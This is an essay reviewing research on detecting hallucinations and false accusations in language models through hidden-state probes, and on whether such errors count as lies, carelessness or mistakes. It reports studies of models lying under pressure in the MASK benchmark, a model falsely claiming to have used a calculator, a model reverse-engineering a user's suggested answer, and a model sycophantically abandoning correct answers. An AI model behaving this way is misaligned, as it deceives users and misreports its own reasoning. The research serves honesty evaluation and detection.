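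The figure of 0.93 also needs a baseline. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many detectors succeed by using information about the question, such as its subject area, that has nothing to do with a particular model's knowledge. They estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of model information ≈ total performance − performance from question information

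Page views are a rough substitute for the last term. They can be looked up without running the model, and they gave an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations, so the hidden states added only about 0.06. Other shortcuts may account for part of that gain. Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on one dataset varied greatly between subject areas, so a detector could do well by identifying the area. Cheang and colleagues' data combine four kinds of question, so a probe could likewise benefit from identifying the kind of question if the model is, for example, better at birth dates than at mothers' names.

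### A test that sets the strength of the link

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by controlling the associations. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, university and employer, and trained small models on text about 10,000 of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was random.

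Some detectors, including linear probes on hidden states, worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not fix this.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control what these models had learned, so they estimated the strength of a link from Wikipedia:

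overlap = (articles that mention both the question's subjects and the answer) / (articles that mention either)

For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing where it was highest. The researchers could test GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 only through their outputs. When the overlap was high, both models gave their answers higher confidence ratings and repeated them more consistently. The researchers conclude that strong associations make models more confident even when they are wrong.

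This is good independent evidence that associations hide errors, from larger models than Cheang and colleagues used. It also complicates the case of the stranger, because the unfamiliar people in the controlled experiment had no history in the training text, but their surnames did. If years of news coverage had connected one family with smuggling, a model might confidently attribute smuggling to an unrelated person with the same surname. The risk would be even greater for the schoolteacher Colin Wraxby, who shares his full name with a convicted cricketer.

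Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. In their simplified setting, a visible feature correctly predicts the labels (+1 or −1) in one part of the data 99 percent of the time, while the remaining labels are random. The best prediction in the regular part has a strength of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, under technical assumptions, a model that memorises its training examples and also generalises well will approach this strength on new cases in the regular part. A filter that blocks answers below a fixed confidence threshold will therefore let these guesses through if the threshold is under 0.98. A model that memorised every example and learned no regularities would be easy to filter, but useless on new cases. The proof concerns kernel regression, a much simpler method than a language model, and applies to confidence rather than to hidden states in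 general.

### Whether the model had the right answer

An associated hallucination can arise in two ways. A model may have learned that the court acquitted Quillfeather and still write "convicted", or it may have learned about the trial but never the verdict. Blocking attention to her name doesn't distinguish these cases, because the answer depends on the name in both. Only a model that had learned the verdict could have represented the claim as false by comparing it with a fact it had learned.

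Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) came closer to this distinction when they sorted errors in an earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. For each error, they checked whether the right answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in the output of any MLP layer at the subject's name. They attributed the error to a failure to select the answer if it did, and to a lack of information about the subject if it didn't. By this rule, failures of selection made up 78 percent of the errors in Llama-2 7B and 33 percent in GPT-J.

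These shares are much higher than the 16 percent of errors that Cheang and colleagues classed as associated, but Yu and colleagues looked for the right answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues measured how much the wrong answer depended on the name. The questions also differed. Those in the earlier study included capital cities, and a country's name is far more likely to rank highly by chance than the name of someone's mother. Neither study's result should be taken as the general share of errors that a model makes despite having learned the right answer.

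Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested for the right answer more directly. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters general-knowledge questions. For questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, they looked for prompts with the same meaning that led it to answer incorrectly. They compared these errors with errors on questions that the model consistently got wrong. Steering the hidden states reduced errors by up to 22 percent on questions the model could answer, but by less than 8 percent on the others.

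The difference suggests that models sometimes err even when they could give the right answer, which their degree of recall alone would not reveal. Simhi and colleagues also found cases where models were highly certain of a wrong answer despite being able to give the right one. General-purpose methods for reducing errors did especially badly on these cases, while probes trained specifically for them did 1 to 5 percent better than existing methods. Confident errors may therefore be detectable, but the gain so far is small.

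In Quillfeather's case, researchers could first ask the model in several ways whether the court convicted her. If it consistently answered that the court acquitted her but then wrote "convicted" in a biography, the error would be of a kind that steering can sometimes correct. If it had never learned the verdict, a probe would have no stored verdict to find.

Cheang and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their title suggests. They studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested short completions instead of biographies or conversations. Choe and colleagues found that recall works differently in Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the internal signs of an associated hallucination may also differ in those models.

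The choice of hidden state may also matter. The last-token detector used the final layer, but Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction became dominant in the middle layers. The detector also read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it would miss any signal that appeared only after the model wrote "convicted".

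## Whether the signal survives in text the model writes itself

Most of the probes described so far classified single sentences or short answers. A chatbot asked about Ada Quillfeather would probably write several paragraphs, with a false bribery conviction among her real elections and offices. A detector would have to pick out that claim from text in which nearly everything else may be true.

### Plausible falsehoods

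Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions produced some false sentences that no model would be likely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, examined how much the results depended on such easy cases. They first repeated the original experiment and got almost the same accuracy for Llama-2-7B, 82.8 percent compared with 83.0.

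They then used the model itself to select more plausible falsehoods. For each true sentence, they substituted every alternative value in the data and calculated the perplexity of the result, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

They kept a true sentence only if its perplexity was among the lowest 10 percent of the candidates, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They kept a false sentence only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. For example, they replaced "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" with "Tantalum has the symbol Tm". Llama-2-7B's best average accuracy on the new sentences was 77 percent. Accuracy on cities stayed at about 93 percent, while accuracy on animals fell from 78 to 63 percent. Since many of the false sentences were now more probable than the true ones,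 the probes must have detected something besides plausibility.

Accuracy dropped more when the models wrote the statements themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7b each TriviaQA question ten times and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. They kept only questions that a model got right about half the time, assuming that it had learned those facts but was prone to getting them wrong. Llama-2-7B, for instance, wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". This left 4,978 sentences for Llama-2-7B from 14 quiz sources. They trained new probes on 13 sources at a time and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 59 percent for Llama-2-7B and 58 percent for OPT-6.7b, compared with about 50 for guessing. Adjusting the probes' cutoff did not help, and two other question sets gave similar results.

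This test is deliberately hard. Like Gekhman and colleagues' rankings, it includes right and wrong answers to every question, so a probe can't succeed by detecting obscure names or difficult questions. It has to distinguish two claims about the same subject, as a detector for false accusations would. But a model that is right half the time may just be guessing between two candidates, in which case there would be no stored fact for the probe to find. Gekhman and colleagues had more success with newer models, but ranking is easier because it doesn't require one cutoff that works for every question.

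### Checking long answers against the web

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studied newer models and much longer texts. The researchers assembled about 24,000 prompts, including 500 requests for biographies of notable people and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. They also asked the models for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which tends to make models invent details.

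Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations) and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". To count as supported, an entity had to be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event should have failed.

The labels contain a fair number of errors, so some of a probe's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. A human annotator checked the labels for 50 entities and agreed with 84 percent of them. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia, the labeling procedure caught 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

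The researchers counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated. A web search would find nothing about a private citizen like Edwin Tarrowby, so the true year he qualified as a surveyor and the invented year of his conviction would both be labeled hallucinated. A probe trained on such labels learns to detect unsupported claims, whether or not they are false.

### A score for every token

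The simplest probe by Obeso and colleagues is linear, like the one Poulis and colleagues trained on city statements, but it scores every token as the model writes it. It uses the token's hidden state about 95 percent of the way through the model's layers. Signals of error concentrate in a few answer tokens, so an entity's score is its highest token score. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. If the tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a cutoff of 0.5 would catch the error using the highest score, but miss it using the average of about 0.33.

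Training combines two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on each entity's highest score)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each entity.

A second version of the probe uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of trainable weights to the layers below the probe and trains them with the probe. The LoRA probes detect more errors, but partly by changing the hidden states, so the linear probes are better evidence of what a model already represents.

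LoRA can also change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. When the researchers penalised changes to the model's output probabilities, accuracy rose to 71.2 percent and detection was almost as good.

The researchers compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Two, perplexity and entropy, use next-token probabilities. For the third, semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten continuations, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they varied. The table gives AUROCs for the probes and for the best of the three uncertainty measures in each case. The researchers did not train on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

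| Test | 8B: uncertainty | 8B: linear | 8B: LoRA | 70B: uncertainty | 70B: linear | 70B: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The columns refer to Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Three other models gave similar results on LongFact, even though the researchers trained each probe on only 2,000 answers. The linear probes scored 0.82 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.84 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-Small-24B, and the LoRA probes scored between 0.87 and 0.89.

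The probes have a clear advantage on long answers, but on short ones the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than entropy. The high TriviaQA scores also contrast with the 59 percent accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found on questions from the same collection. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. A probe can do well on those by detecting that a question is hard or a name is unfamiliar. Servedio and colleagues selected questions in a way that prevents this. The models and measures differ too, but the opposite choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. The long answers also mix familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so recognizing the subject may account for part of the probes' success on them.

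Asking the models about their own long answers worked poorly. Obeso and colleagues showed a model a sentence it had written and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Training the models to answer this question improved the results only slightly.

### Transfer between tasks and models

On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers. On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not eliminate the difference. Developers therefore can't rely on trivia questions to train a detector for biographies. The results on MATH are more encouraging, because probes trained on labelled entities still predicted which answers were wrong on problems that contain no such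 entities.

Obeso and colleagues also had one model process text that another had written. LoRA probes on the second model typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC lower than probes on the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models detected errors better, and smaller models' errors were easier to detect. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) is a later paper on this kind of detection and concerns errors in individual spans of text.

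A company could therefore monitor a chatbot with a separate model, at some extra cost. But when the signal can be read from another model's hidden states, as in Ashuach and colleagues' tests, a high score is weaker evidence about what the model that wrote the accusation represents.

### Real names and an invented link

Suppose Ada Quillfeather stood trial for bribery at Leeds Crown Court in March 2019 but was not convicted, and a chatbot writes, "In March 2019, Leeds Crown Court convicted Ada Quillfeather of bribery." The only error is the word "convicted". A detector that checks only entities, such as names, dates and citations, can miss this error because the entities are all correct.

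Obeso and colleagues describe such relational errors, in which a model falsely links real entities, as the core limitation of their method. Their training procedure could make the problem worse because it treats any token outside a labelled entity as correct. If the annotator did not include "convicted" in an entity, the probe would learn to give that false word a low score. Tokens inside entities get ten times as much weight, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

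The labels do capture some false links. When the annotator could not trace an error to a single name or number, it sometimes marked a longer phrase. One was a whole clause about the US Senate never ratifying something because a named senator opposed it. But these longer phrases were a minority. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the median entity was 5 tokens long and 90 percent had 13 or fewer.

The amount of detail in an accusation may therefore affect whether a probe detects it. "A judge in York jailed Edwin Tarrowby for 26 months on 9 May 2014" contains an invented prison term and an invented date, and either could trigger the probe. The only entity in "Ada Quillfeather took bribes" is a real person. If so, the probe would tend to miss simple accusations while detecting detailed ones, although Obeso and colleagues did not test this.

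A more flexible probe would not fix the problem if it learned from the same labels. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on Obeso and colleagues' data for Qwen-2.5-7B. They report that it raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.90 to 0.95, but it found only 57 percent of the hallucinations, compared with 53 percent for a linear probe. The AUROC figures need checking because they match the reported accuracies to four decimal places.

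### Detectors that score whole claims

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a detector on claims from biographies. They gave models thousands of prompts such as "Write a biography of person X". GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, then reasoned about each one and labelled it supported, unsupported or too general to judge. For example, "Ada Quillfeather was convicted of bribery" would get its own label, even if every name in it was correct.

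The detector is a small transformer of about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the language model. It receives information about every token in the answer and a marker showing which tokens belong to the claim, then gives the claim a single score. It can score a claim only once the claim is complete, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probe can work mid-sentence.

Shelmanov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing gets a score equal to the share of all claims that are unsupported. The table shows the results on biographies of 100 famous people.

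| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Best method without training on labels | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Shelmanov and colleagues' detector | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Scoring whole claims is therefore feasible but far from reliable. The detector also worked on topics it was not trained on, but less well. For historical events, it scored 0.37 with Mistral 7B, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

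The best version used token probabilities and how strongly each token attended to the few tokens before it, but no hidden states. It scored 0.64 on a validation set. A version that used only hidden states scored 0.58, and adding hidden states to the best version lowered its score to 0.59. The researchers think hidden states contain so much information about particular topics that the detector memorises its training examples. A model evidently processes unsupported claims differently from supported ones, but the difference could equally reflect the model's uncertainty about the next word, so these results don't show that it represents falsehood.

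*FactSelfCheck* (2025) represents a text as a knowledge graph, a set of links between named things, and scores each fact separately. This format suits a claim about a conviction, which links a person to a crime. But the method doesn't use the model's internal states, so it can't show what the model represented internally.

Biographies are the closest these tests come to accusations. The people were well known, and claims about crimes were not scored separately from claims about careers and awards. Obeso and colleagues included legal and biographical prompts in a mixed test set but do not give separate results for either type. Their linear probes scored 0.87 and 0.89 on the full set for the two Llama models. No published study appears to have tested an internal-state detector on true and false allegations about named people.

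### How many flagged claims would be invented

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about people, 50 of them invented and the rest true. A detector that catches 80 percent of the invented claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones would flag 40 invented claims and 95 true ones.

| | Invented | True | Total |
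|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims, or about 30 percent, are invented. In general, if b is the share of claims that are invented, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged claims that are invented = r b / [r b + f (1 − b)]

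With the same detector, this share would be about 7 percent if 10 of the 1,000 claims were invented, and 77 percent if 290 were. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases. The assumed detector is also slightly better than the real ones. On LongFact, Obeso and colleagues' best probe detected 72 percent of hallucinated entities at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10 percent of supported ones.

False alarms also add up over a long answer. In one of Shelmanov and colleagues' tests, 800 answers contained 18,852 claims, or about 24 each. If a detector had a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, independently of the others, an entirely accurate answer with 24 claims would have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of at least one flag, so blocking every answer with a flagged claim would block nearly all answers of that length.

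Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer short questions from SimpleQA whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28 to 50 percent, but the share it attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10.

Flags could be more useful for deciding which claims to check. In the illustration, someone who looked up the 135 flagged claims in reliable records could remove 40 of the 50 invented claims without deleting any true ones. The remaining 10 would probably include a disproportionate number of errors based on strong associations, such as a claim that an acquitted person was convicted, because probes detect these errors poorly.

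## When a false accusation would be a lie, carelessness or a mistake

Suppose three newspapers falsely report that a court convicted Ada Quillfeather of bribery. The first reporter had read the acquittal and wrote the opposite to ruin her. The second wanted a strong ending and never looked up the verdict. The third trusted a court clerk who had confused two cases. Only the first reporter lied; the second was careless, and the third made a mistake. A detector can flag the false sentence without distinguishing these cases, but we have to distinguish them before calling a language model dishonest.

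Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, adopt a standard philosophical definition of lying. If B is what the speaker believes and S is the statement, then

lying = stating S, where S ≠ B, with the intent that the audience accept S as true

Under this definition, whether a report is a lie doesn't depend on whether it is true. The reporter who trusted the clerk was honest but inaccurate. If the reporter, still believing the clerk, had written as a favour to Quillfeather that the court acquitted her, the report would have been a lie even though it was true.

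The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the remaining case in *On Bullshit* (1986). A bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The reporter who never looked up the verdict is a bullshitter in this sense, though most people would just call this carelessness.

A model can only have lied if it had a belief and an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have either.

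### The case for beliefs

The best argument that models have beliefs starts from the way beliefs guide both what people say and what they do. A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will drive to Paris when told to go to the capital. Ren and colleagues point out that a model asked for directions from the south of France to the capital similarly gives directions to Paris. A model that had learned of Quillfeather's acquittal in this way would report the verdict and also advise her that she could truthfully tell an employer that the court had not convicted her.

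Ren and colleagues also cite evidence that models represent the world internally, including the Othello experiment and structured representations of space and time in Llama 2. In their own tests, larger models gave consistent answers to related questions more often than smaller ones. They accept that people still dispute whether this amounts to belief "in the human sense".

A language model that only predicts the next word might still represent whether claims are true, because doing so could help it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, replying to the common objection that such a model can't know anything. They say the objection confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. They present the idea as a hypothesis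 worth taking seriously and leave open whether any current model has beliefs.

### The case for indifference

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue the opposite in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They say that developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, and that the same process produces both true and false sentences. They consider "hallucination" a misleading word for the false ones because it suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has briefly misperceived it. They distinguish soft bullshit, speech made without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, which requires no intentions.

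Herrmann and Levinstein's reply shows that a text predictor could represent the truth, but Frankfurt's bullshitter may also know the truth and not be guided by it. Finding a truth direction in a model therefore wouldn't refute Hicks and his colleagues' argument. Stronger evidence against it would be that a model becomes less likely to make a claim when it represents the claim as false or unsupported.

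The evidence on whether language models are indifferent to truth is mixed. Some models in the recognition experiments represented invented names as unfamiliar but still answered every question about them, which is close to a clear case of indifference. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined such questions by default, so at least one internal signal related to truth affected what it wrote. Indifference therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, rather than being inherent in predicting text.

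### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** the representation should be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn. It may be wrong about others.
- **Coherence:** sentences with the same meaning should get the same score, a sentence and its negation should get opposite scores, and the method should also work on combinations such as "A and B".
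- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read the representation in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it chooses what to write.

No condition is enough by itself, since a probe can be accurate or coherent while tracking something that only coincides with truth, such as what most Westerners believe. But researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, yet a model that gives a high score to "even" should give a low one to "odd". Similarly, a probe's scores for "A court convicted Edwin Tarrowby of fraud" and "No court has convicted Edwin Tarrowby of fraud" should be opposites, and a researcher could check this without knowing anything about him.

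Uniformity is the most debatable of the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't yet read. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

By these standards, the truth directions found so far do best on accuracy, at least for ordinary facts. They are coherent only from the middle layers onward, and only partly uniform, since probes trained on factual statements barely detected sycophantic lying. The evidence that models use these directions comes mainly from prompts that ask a model to label a statement true or false.

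Showing that a model uses a belief is also harder than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a speaker deceive as well as inform. A model lying about Quillfeather might use its representation of the acquittal to work out what to avoid saying. Deleting that representation could then make the model more truthful, or just more random, so researchers can't assume that a belief in use always pushes the output towards the truth.

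### Measuring honesty under pressure

Ren and colleagues avoid the question of internal representation by defining a model's beliefs by its answers. Their benchmark, MASK, consists of about 1,500 examples written by people, 1,000 of them public. Each contains a factual proposition, neutral questions about it and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false.

The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief about the proposition and can't have lied about it. The researchers then compare the belief with the statement made under pressure to measure honesty, and with the facts to measure accuracy.

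The documentation of Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the benchmark, includes an example about an accusation. The benchmark treats as fact that a person committed voter fraud by submitting fraudulent requests for absentee ballots. The model plays that person's communications officer, with instructions to protect the client's image "by any means necessary", and a user demands a yes-or-no answer. A model that confirms the fraud when asked neutrally but denies it in this role counts as lying. This is a false denial of a supposedly true accusation, the reverse of Tarrowby's case. The same design would also work for a press officer told to smear an innocent opponent.

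In the original results from early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2 among the models listed. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its reports of having lied matched the researchers' labels 84 percent of the time.

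Some newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, honesty scores range from about 42 to 96 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 with extended reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, equal to the best earlier Claude result. But Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a project preview from June 2026, reports that most of seven newer models still fit the old pattern, but two were far more honest than their computing power would predict and were also among the most accurate.

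The scores need careful reading because they count everything except a lie as honest:

honesty score = 1 − share of lies = share of honest answers + share of evasions and missing beliefs

According to Scale Labs, evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. A model with a score of 96 may therefore have openly stated its belief in only 61 to 71 percent of cases. The LessWrong forum post *smarter models lie less* criticises the score for this reason and argues for also publishing the share of honest answers.

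Ren and colleagues also build the intent to deceive into MASK's scenarios and don't check separately whether the model has it, so what they count as a lie may be hard to distinguish from obedient role-play. When a user only asks who Edwin Tarrowby is, nothing in the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive anyone.

It may even be unclear whether the model has a belief about him. If it gave different answers each time someone asked whether he had been convicted of a crime, MASK would record no belief, and the false biography wouldn't be a lie. But if training had taught the model to answer "no" to any question about a stranger's crimes, its answers would be consistent, and MASK would record a belief even though the model had learned nothing about him.

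### Why training rewards a guess

A model may invent an accusation without any belief or motive if its training rewarded guessing. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Part of their argument concerns the initial training on text, where a model has to learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, one by one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The problem is worse for Tarrowby, whose life story doesn't appear in the text at all.

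The other part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. On 100 questions about what obscure people did for a living, a model with a 5 percent chance of guessing each answer correctly earns about 5 points if it always guesses and 0 if it always declines. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the one that guesses, even though it makes about 95 false statements about people.

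Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess with a 5 percent chance of success is then worth 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 points, so declining is much better. A guess with a 90 percent chance is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A developer could set a higher threshold for accusations than for birthdays. At 0.99, a wrong answer would cost 99 points.

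Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. It would score higher than Mythos 5 on a test that counted only right answers, but its net score was slightly lower.

This account fits carelessness better than lying. A student who guesses in an exam deceives nobody, since everyone knows that students guess. But the same guess in a biography can mislead readers, because it is written in the same confident tone as the facts around it. Incentives explain why models guess, but they don't show whether a model represents a particular guess as a guess while writing it.

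### A guessed cosine and a borrowed answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it explained its reasoning. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and traced which features contributed to each word. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to check the result.

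When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's explanation matched the trace, in which it took the square root of 64 and got 8. When the problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation in the trace. They classify this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, although they can't exclude some computation that their method missed.

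In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The actual cosine is about 0.755, if the angle is in radians. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps changed to arrive at the new one. But on the square root, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

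These examples show that a written explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same point about newer reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). The examples are hand-picked successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also doesn't explain why the model paid attention to the user's hint.

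The cosine example contains two false statements. The number was a guess and not a lie, because the model had no better value for the cosine. The statement about the calculator is more likely to be a lie, because a model that consistently says it has no calculator when asked neutrally would be contradicting its own belief by MASK's standard. The same can happen in an accusation. If a chatbot writes, "According to court records, Edwin Tarrowby has a conviction for fraud", the conviction may be a blind guess. But the model's context shows whether it searched any court records, so the claim to have a source could be a lie even when the accusation isn't.

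### When the user suggests the accusation

A user who asks, "Wasn't Edwin Tarrowby convicted of fraud?" supplies the accusation, much as the other user supplied the 4. *Not One Belief* (October 2026) measures how such messages affect a model's answer and internal signals. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. The table shows what happened after different user replies.

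| User's reply | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without offering another | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

When a user mentioned a wrong answer, the model abandoned 65 percent of its right ones. It abandoned fewer when the reply also contradicted it, so the tone mattered less than the content. Other models kept more of their right answers. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave up only 8 right answers when a user contradicted it and stated a wrong one.

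The study also used a probe trained to predict whether the model's first answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average, or by 0.32 on questions not used to train the probe. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer. In this model, the signal seems to follow whichever answer the model settles on, whether or not it is true. Llama-3-8B showed the same effect, but smaller, and four other models did not show it reliably on new questions. The study does not claim that the signal causes the model to keep its answer. Still, a company that ran such a probe late in a conversation might find that a repeated accusation scores as more credible than it did at first, with no new evidence.

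Another measure, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, moved the opposite way. After the user talked the model out of a right answer, it gave its new, wrong answer a probability 0.85 lower on average than it had given the original. The model had adopted the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which looks a lot like lying under MASK's definition. But this happened on only 30 answers from one small model, and the contradiction in the conversation may have lowered the rating. A fair test would have the model rate the disputed answer again in a new conversation.

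A model that repeated a user's accusation against Tarrowby while rating it as unlikely would be sycophantic. If the model had learned nothing about him and accepted the accusation, it would be gullible, and most people would call that a mistake.

### From internal evidence to a verdict

The table matches four kinds of internal evidence with the verdict that each best supports.

| Internal evidence | Example | Verdict | Remedy |
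|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls a contrary fact and uses it in other answers | It tells most users that the court acquitted Quillfeather, but writes "convicted" for her rival's campaign | A lie if the falsehood serves a goal, otherwise a slip | Train for honesty under pressure, and check drafts against the model's own direct answers |
| Something overrides a warning signal | The signal for an unfamiliar name would normally make the model decline, but it answers because the user insists | Carelessness | Penalise wrong guesses in training, and strengthen the link between the signal and declining |
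| A probe can read a signal that has no effect on behaviour | Deleting the signal for "false" leaves the word "convicted" in place | A mistake by the model | Use a separate monitor to hold back or check flagged claims |
| No signal | The hidden states behind "fraud" look like those behind a true sentence | A mistake | Give the model reliable records, and allow no accusation without a source |

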